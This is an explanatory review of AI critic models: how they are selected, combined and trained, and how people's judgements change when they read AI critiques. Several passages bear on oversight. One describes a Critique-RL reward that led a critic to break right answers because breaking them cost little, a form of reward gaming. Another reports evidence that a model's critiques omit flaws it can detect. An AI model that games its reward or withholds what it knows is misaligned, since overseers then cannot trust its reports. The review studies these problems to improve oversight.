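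General benchmarks can mislead someone choosing a critic because they measure how well a model answers questions. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models as critics on six sets of mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, had an average F1 of 20%, compared with 34% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. The 72-billion-parameter versions scored 48% and 55%, respectively.

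*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly. When the same models acted as critics, GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of their verdicts. Judging these models by their answers would therefore exaggerate how much they differ as critics. But when errors are rare, a critic can miss most of them and still score high on agreement or accuracy.

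A critique benchmark tests the skill a critic needs, but it uses mistakes made by models other than the one the critic will check, and often about half the answers in it are wrong. A critic that scores well on such a benchmark may raise too many false alarms when it checks a more accurate model.

### A worked selection

Suppose people have labelled 200 of an answering model's answers, 140 as right and 60 as wrong. Three critics each review all 200, and the model revises every answer a critic flags. Assume that, of the flagged answers, the model corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils half of the right ones.

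| Critic | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Repaired | Broken | Final accuracy | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 60 | 42 of 140 | 24 | 21 | 71.5% | $20 |
| B | 36 of 60 | 6 of 140 | 18 | 3 | 77.5% | $12 |
| C | 32 of 60 | 4 of 140 | 16 | 2 | 77.0% | $2 |

Critic A has the highest recall, 80%, and the highest recovery rate, 40%. But its false alarms lead to almost as many correct answers becoming wrong as it corrects, so accuracy rises by only 1.5 points, from 70% to 71.5%. Critic B catches fewer errors but raises accuracy by 7.5 points.

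At these recovery and harm rates, critic A would beat B if the answering model were right less than about 44% of the time. A also has the higher verifier gain, since 89% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 85% for B, although it rejects 90 of the 200 answers.

The choice between B and C is less clear because they differ by only one answer. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate *p* measured on *n* answers. For a rate near 30% measured on 200 answers, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. B's recovery rate is also 30%, but it is measured on only the 60 wrong answers, so its standard error is about 6 points.

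All three critics reviewed the same answers, so when comparing two of them, the developer can ignore the questions where both led to the same result. Suppose B and C led to different results on 13 questions, with B ahead on seven and C on six. A split that close could easily be chance, and confirming a half-point advantage would take roughly 10,000 labelled answers. C costs a sixth as much, so it's the sensible choice. The 12-answer gap between A and B is more convincing. If B were ahead on 21 questions and A on nine, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

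Labelling will probably cost more than running the critics. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim, and at that rate labels for 200 single-claim answers would cost $1,500.

### Why the best critic depends on the answering model

Direct comparisons of these rules on factual questions are scarce, and the closest evidence comes from mathematics. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for the best combination of models for a task. One test used nine models as both answerers and critics, and tried all 81 pairings on 200 mathematics problems, with up to three retries per problem.

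With Claude Opus 4.6 as the answering model, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 98.8%, depending on the critic. With the much older Claude 3 Haiku, it ranged from 54.4% to 89.7%. Opus made so few mistakes that the critic had little to correct.

The ranking of critics also changed with the answering model. Claude 3 Haiku was the worst critic for six of the nine models, including itself, but the best for Ministral 3 8B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Next 80B. Its lead with those three was at most 2.6 points, which could be luck. It may also have objected less often, which would help if retries made those models less accurate overall. The paper reports only final accuracy, so its results can't show whether this happened.

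The 81 results allow a rough comparison of selection rules. The table averages accuracy over the answering models, with and without Claude 3 Haiku among them. Of the nine models, Opus scored highest on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest.

| Rule for choosing the critic | All nine answering models | Without Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Each model reviews itself | 83.8% | 87.4% |
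| Always Claude 3 Haiku, lowest on GPQA | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Always Opus 4.6, highest on GPQA | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Best partner for each model | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Always using Opus as the critic appears much better than self-critique, almost entirely because of the results on Claude 3 Haiku's answers. On the other eight models' answers, the models that scored best and worst on GPQA were almost equally good critics.

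Choosing the best critic for each model raised the score by less than two points over always using Opus, and even this probably overstates the gain. The same problems were used to choose and score the winners, so some critics won partly by luck. Developers can get a fairer estimate by testing the winner on labelled answers that weren't used to choose it. The paper also counts only 14,961 results, not the 16,200 expected from 81 pairs and 200 problems, so the scores come from slightly different sets of problems.

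A better answering model often helped more than a better critic. Claude 3 Haiku with Opus as its critic scored 89.7% and cost $2.26 for the whole test. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, reviewing its own answers, scored 94.5% and cost 8 cents. Hua and colleagues report no results without a critic, so the test doesn't show how much any of the critics helped.

They also tested a different division of labour on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. A planner model decided what to do, and a solver model with search tools did the work. Opus was the best solver, but when it was the planner, accuracy was only about 32% whichever model was the solver. It tended to answer from memory, and in seven of its nine pairings the solver never ran. The cheap Ministral 3 8B handed the work over more reliably, and with Opus as its solver the pair reached 74.3% accuracy. Strict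 scoring may explain part of the gap, since a correct but wordy answer can fail an exact match.

A critic's value can similarly depend on the model that revises the answer. A critic that explains an error without correcting it may help a strong reviser but not a weak one.

The models' reputations were a poor guide to which pairs would work well. On HotpotQA, the pairs a language model chose from descriptions of the candidates averaged 34.1%, while testing about a quarter of the pairs at random and keeping the best gave 72.3%.

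Testing all 81 pairs cost $124 for mathematics and $52 for HotpotQA. A cheaper method, UCB-E, gives each pair a score of *s* + √(*a*/*n*), where *s* is its average result so far, *n* is the number of questions tried, and *a* sets how much to favour pairs with few results. It tests the highest-scoring pair on a few more questions, updates the score and repeats. With a fifth of the tests, it cut the cost to $35 and found pairs that averaged 98.4% in mathematics, compared with 98.8% for the best pair.

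### Choosing a model for each question

A router could choose a different critic for each question. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system for mathematics in which the critic, called the controller, chooses the answering model. The controller sends a problem to one of three models and checks the answer. If it accepts the answer, the process stops. Otherwise it sends the problem, the rejected answer and its critique to another model.

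In training, each decision earns 0.5 points if the chosen model solves the problem and another 0.5 if the controller's verdict on the previous answer is right. Choosing the strongest model loses 0.25 points, choosing the middle one loses 0.125, and choosing the weakest loses nothing. These deductions teach the controller to use the weakest model that will succeed. Without them, it sent every problem to the strongest model.

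It is hard to judge how difficult a problem is from the question alone. When the controller could choose only once, it sent 45% of the problems that needed the middle model to the weakest one. It was better at judging answers. In one set-up, it caught 77% of the wrong answers from the two weaker models and rejected 7% of the right ones.

This system averaged 80.5% across seven sets of problems, compared with 69.1% for the best router that chose only once and 85.9% for the strongest model alone. Fang and colleagues report that the strongest model received fewer than 25% of the calls. But a problem can take up to three calls, so a quarter of the calls can cover far more than a quarter of the problems. On a set of 30 competition problems, one weaker model solved two alone and another solved three, while the full system solved 25, so the strongest model almost certainly wrote most of those 25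 answers.

The study doesn't test whether the critique's content helped the next model or whether the verdict alone was enough. A router that picked critics would also need more training data, because the developer would have to run every critic and the resulting revision on every training question.

### Combining several critics

A developer who uses a panel of critics doesn't have to choose just one, but still has to decide how many must flag an answer before acting on it. Suppose two critics each have 50% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent.

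If the system acts when either critic flags a claim, it misses a false claim only when both critics miss it, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Recall rises to 75%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If the system acts only when both critics flag a claim, recall falls to 25% and the false-alarm rate to 1%.

Real critics share mistakes, which makes a second critic less useful. If each critic flags a share *r* of the claims and their error similarity is *s*, they both flag a share *r*² + *s* × *r*(1 − *r*). The table gives the results for independent critics and for a similarity of 0.5 on both true and false claims. The precision figures are for a set of claims of which 10% are false.

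| Rule | Error similarity | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | – | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Either flag | 0 | 75% | 19% | 30% |
| Either flag | 0.5 | 62.5% | 14.5% | 32% |
| Both flags | 0 | 25% | 1% | 74% |
| Both flags | 0.5 | 37.5% | 5.5% | 43% |

Critics that share mistakes catch fewer errors than independent critics when a flag from either one is enough. When both must flag a claim, they catch more errors than independent critics, but their false-alarm rate is over five times as high because they often object to the same true claims. At a similarity of 1, adding the second critic has no effect under either rule.

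Claude and GPT-5.4 found 35 of the same planted errors in Song's study, compared with about 24 expected from independent reviewers. This overlap implies an error similarity of about 0.3.

A third independent critic with the same rates would allow a two-out-of-three vote. That would keep recall at 50% and reduce the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2.8%, but it would take three times as much compute as one critic.

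Votes are harder to count when critics write free text, because one critic may flag a sentence and another only a date within it. Morandi notes that a model reading all the reports can still combine them when no majority exists.

Panels can also choose among finished answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Multi-Agent Verification, which uses several existing models as verifiers to pick one of many sampled answers. Like voting, this fails if none of the sampled answers is right. A panel can avoid that limit by passing its critiques to a reviser.

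### Training a critic instead

If none of the available models is a good critic, a developer can train one, for example by rewarding it when its critique leads to a correct revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for code, checking the revised programs by running them. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this reward alone makes critics more helpful to the reviser but leaves them poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

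They tried three versions of the reward on school mathematics. Two of them, which rewarded correct revisions or improvement over the first answer, made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The third was meant to encourage corrections, but it made the critic too aggressive. It gave 1 point for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right and nothing if the revision was wrong. Breaking a right answer lost the critic only 0.2 points, so a critic that broke four right answers for every wrong one it repaired still scored higher than one that changed nothing.

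The solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns rewards only for correct verdicts. In the second, it also earns rewards for correct revisions, with a smaller reward for verdicts, and the training discourages large changes from the first stage.

On the MATH problem set, the answering model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 45.7% with no critic, 53.9% with a critic trained only on revisions and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The revision-only critic gave correct verdicts 71.4% of the time, and the two-stage critic 85.2%. The verdict reward may account for only part of the difference. With a smaller model, removing this reward and the related safeguard from the second stage lowered accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.3%.

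Critique and revision require extra calls, so Xi and colleagues also compared their method with a vote among three times as many plain answers. Their method was still more efficient.

### Small critics for larger models

DeepCritic, from the paper of the same name, is a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on longer critiques. To produce them, a 72-billion-parameter model critiqued each step of a solution, then critiqued its own critique and merged the two. The smaller model learned to imitate about 4,500 of these critiques and was then trained further on 40,700 solutions with human labels. Its average F1 rose from 34% to 67%, above GPT-4o's 58%.

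The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after two answering models revised the solutions each critic had rejected.

| Critic | Qwen2.5-7B answers | Qwen2.5-72B answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepCritic, 7B | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80.0% | 83.4% |

Training turned a critic that lowered accuracy into one that raised it, even for an answering model ten times its size. With the critiques, the larger model corrected 30% of its wrong answers, compared with 18% for the smaller one.

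But a ready-made model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did better still. Yang and colleagues report its results separately because its critiques often contained the right answer, so the results don't show how well it criticises. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants correct answers, and for that purpose picking this model would have been better than training one.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used small critics without training them first. With critiques from a model about a quarter of its size, Phi-4 improved from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. With a smaller Qwen critic, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0% on competition mathematics, a gain of two problems out of 60.

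The study has no control in which the strong model revises without a critique, so simply having a second attempt may explain much of this. Another test in the study supports that explanation for IFEval. The test allowed 16 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On IFEval, Phi-4 scored 77.8% without critiques, 90.8% with them and 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones. The corresponding scores on GPQA were 83.8%, 90.4% and 83.3%, so the content of the critiques mattered much more there.

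The researchers also trained strong models to behave as if they had received a useful critique, so that the models wouldn't need a critic later. Average accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% after ten. This method also needs an answer key, because it keeps only critiques that lead to correct revisions.

### Trained critics on factual tasks

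Checking an answer against a table is more like fact-checking than checking mathematics is. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to detect when an answer contains a wrongly copied value or omits a relevant row. They trained it on Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of questions, with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Training raised the critic's F1 from 69.5% to 78.2% on a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound passages. The critic also did better on other sets of tables and on other models' answers.

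A second version of the critic learned from errors that simple rules had inserted into answers. It improved on material similar to its training data but got worse on financial tables and on answers from Llama 4 Scout, a model from another company. It seems to have learned to spot the inserted errors rather than real mistakes.

Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 6.9 points in all nine combinations of model and question set when the answering model retried any passage the better critic rejected. The paper's headline gain of 12 points comes from using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the critic and giving it the answer key, which a real system wouldn't have.

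*RLAC* (2025) describes training a model to write biographies while a critic looks for facts that are likely to be wrong. When the critic was trained alongside the writer, the writer ended up producing 21.6 correct facts and 4.8 incorrect ones per biography. When the critic stayed the same, the writer produced 17.8 and 3.8. Training the critic led to biographies with more facts, but about 82% of the facts were correct in both cases.

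## What people gain from reading a critique

A critique can help a person find an error they would have missed alone. If it flags a date as wrong, for example, the person can look up that date, which is easier than searching the whole answer for mistakes.

Readers may not look up a date that a critic disputes. A false objection can sound as convincing as a true one, so they may cross out a correct date. A critic can also mislead readers by approving a wrong date, which makes it look more reliable.

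A critique might help a person find more errors, judge more accurately whether an answer is right, or know when to trust the critic. These don't always go together. Suppose an AI checker is right about 80 of 100 answers, and a person working alone is right about 75, including 15 of the 20 that the checker gets wrong. After reading the checker's verdicts, the person agrees with 72 of the 80 right ones but overrules only 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The person's accuracy has risen from 75% to 80%, but that is no better than the checker alone, and the person now corrects 8 of the checker's errors instead of 15. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting good advice under-reliance.

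### Finding flaws in summaries

The first large test mainly measured how many errors people found. Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. They listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, often omissions, but people also found more serious ones. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

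Readers might list more flaws with critiques only because they believe every objection. To test whether critiques improved readers' judgement, the researchers included summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a flaw that its writer knew about. Readers found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques.

The writers also checked the other objections to their summaries. They judged 71% of them valid when readers had seen critiques and 73% when readers hadn't. But readers with critiques made more objections overall, so invalid objections rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and valid ones from 0.62 to 0.96.

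The test had no independent measure of how good each summary was, so the lower ratings may have been more accurate or merely harsher. Readers also had the source text in front of them, so the result may not carry over to facts about the world.

### What a model detects and what it reports

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's critiques conveyed everything it could detect. They picked the better of two answers to the same question in two ways. The first used the model's own score for whether an answer had a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, with people judging whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was. If the critiques conveyed all the information behind the score, both methods should have picked equally good answers.

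Choosing summaries by the score gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, by about the same margin for small and large models. The score also worked better for logic puzzles, but the critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension. The researchers take the gap on summaries as a sign that the model has relevant knowledge it doesn't put into its critiques. They add that the score may depend on clues other than flaws, such as the writing style of a person whose summaries were often poor.

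### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger critic on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to quote parts of a program and explain what was wrong with them. The model is now old, and most of the results concern programming, but the study shows in detail how people and a critic divide the work.

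The training had four main steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or included invented bugs or trivial complaints.
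3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings.
4. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for when they rated a critique. Critics trained without them did much worse.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more newly inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mostly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know particular programming libraries. The researchers also estimate that matching the gains from CriticGPT's training with a larger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much computation in the initial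 training.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may explain some of the difference. A person had already spotted the natural bugs, so they provide little evidence about whether critics can find natural bugs that people miss.

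CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. To control this trade-off between recall and precision, the researchers generated 28 critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest total of its reward score and a bonus for each passage it quoted. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims. The researchers don't know which setting would help people most.

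In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those of people working alone. The reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison makes the critic look more helpful than it was, because CriticGPT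 had already picked out suspicious answers in the first group but not in the second. Reviewers may also have accepted some false objections.

### Evidence without a verdict

The most useful experiments on factual claims are in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

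The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

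They then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences.

| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
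| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the quoted evidence raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The table's figures for people without help imply an overall accuracy closer to 67%, so the exact size of the gain is unclear. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The people who over-relied on the AI could also see its evidence and warnings that its output might be misleading, so giving sources for each criticism may not be enough to prevent over-reliance if the critic also gives its verdict.

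People judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest. Their combined accuracy was 91.3% when the people had the quoted evidence and 89.3% when they had no help. Practice may explain part of this two-point gain, because the two groups worked at different times and people from earlier rounds could join the later one. In a still later round, more practised people without help reached a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

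In that later round, the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. A system that helps new reviewers may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found that source passages were safer than explanations. In the study, 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation. On average, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an AI's explanation.

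| Supporting material | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% |

The last column is an estimate based on the other figures and the 30% error rate. Overall accuracy differed little because people with explanations missed more wrong answers but accepted more right ones. This is a poor trade if the check is meant to catch errors. People with explanations were about as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

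An honest critic is less dangerous than the study suggests. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed that AI to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. The result is more relevant to cases where a critic misses an error and explains why the answer is right, which could be worse than no critique.

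### When a persuasive fact-check is wrong

In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues measured how people's beliefs changed when an AI fact-checker was right and when it was wrong. In their system, ED2D, two teams of GPT-4o agents use evidence from Wikipedia to debate whether a claim is true, and a panel of AI judges then gives a verdict. The system was right on 77.9% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined.

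The researchers divided 200 people into groups of 25. Each person judged ten true and ten false claims after reading either the claim alone or the claim with ED2D's debate and verdict, the Snopes article, or both. Half of the groups saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and half saw claims it had got wrong. The table averages people's accuracy on true and false claims.

| What people read | ED2D was right | ED2D was wrong |
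|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| ED2D | 80.8% | 47.0% |
| Snopes | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| ED2D and Snopes | 90.2% | 71.8% |

When ED2D wrongly labeled a false claim true, people's average belief in it rose from 3.80 to 4.44 on a seven-point scale, and they became more willing to share it. When it wrongly labeled a true claim false, average belief fell from 4.28 to 2.95. Beliefs shifted even though people had been told that explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and even though they earned a bonus for accurate answers.

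ED2D was right 77.9% of the time, so reading its output would still help on average. The results imply that people would judge about 73% of claims correctly with ED2D, compared with 65% without help and about 78% if they always accepted its verdict. But adding ED2D to a Snopes article would bring almost no overall benefit, because the harm from its errors would nearly cancel the small gains from its correct verdicts. These estimates are rough because the groups were small and each contained different people.

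People who had read ED2D's correct fact-checks also did better at judging ten new claims without help, scoring 75.9% compared with 66.9% for those who had read only the earlier claims. Han and colleagues didn't give this follow-up test to people who had read incorrect fact-checks, so the results don't show whether incorrect fact-checks make people worse at judging later claims.

### A larger test in 2026

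The problem persists with more recent models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported results from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models found difficult. A vote of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time.

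Some people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which divided the task into parts, suggested answers to some and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy changed little. It was 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. Their accuracy rose on questions the model got right, which offset most of this loss in the average.

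Showing people three options did little to make them question the model's first choice. When that choice was wrong but another option was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of lie detection and 16% on a test about emotions in conversations. They couldn't see which option the model had ranked first, so the wrong answer was probably more convincing in itself.

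On one set of factual questions, people's accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's options. Sonnet had a search tool when it answered the same questions alone but not when it wrote the options, so people may simply have received poor ones. The study also didn't test written critiques, and Shi and colleagues caution that differences between the groups don't prove that the help caused the changes. But the results do show that average accuracy can stay the same while people correct far fewer of the model's errors.

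### Design choices

| Design | Tested with people? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quote sources and leave out the verdict | Yes, on factual claims | Helped at first, but not after practice |
| Quote sources and include the reasoning and verdict | Yes, on factual claims | More over-reliance |
| Give arguments for and against the answer | Yes, on factual claims and exam problems | Mixed |
| Let people delete a critic's comments | Yes, mainly on code | Fewer false alarms than the critic alone |
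| Have people judge before they see the AI's view | Partly, with AI advice instead of critiques | Protected right judgements but also wrong ones |
| Show objections with sources after people have judged | No | Unknown |

The best result for two-sided arguments comes from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 58.0% with an explanation that defended the answer, and 46.9% with arguments for and against it. Two-sided arguments also raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 67.7%.

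With only 25 people per group, differences of about seven points could easily be due to chance. People rated the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, so user ratings are a poor way to choose between these designs. In Jain and colleagues' test on factual claims, opposing cases made by AI neither helped nor harmed people's accuracy.

Studies of debate give some further support. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 from AI arguments, without access to the sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports better results for people than for AI judges. In one of its tests, an AI judge gave up right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. A model may therefore be a poor substitute for people when developers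 test how readers will respond to critiques.

Asking people to judge first protects their view from the AI's influence, but can also make them slow to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on medical diagnosis, misinformation and other tasks. When the AI disagreed with their initial judgement, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

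Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This method was 4.45 points more accurate on average than giving one person the AI's advice. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, so the gain depended on the AI usually being right, as it was 77% of the time. The method also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the benefit may come from the extra human judgement.

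None of these studies tested a critic that lists specific objections, quotes a source for each, gives no overall verdict, and shows the objections only after the reader has judged the answer. Shi and colleagues recommend testing two of these features, showing evidence without a verdict and having people judge first, on answers where the model is confident but wrong. People may never see those answers if the system sends them only the ones the model is unsure about.
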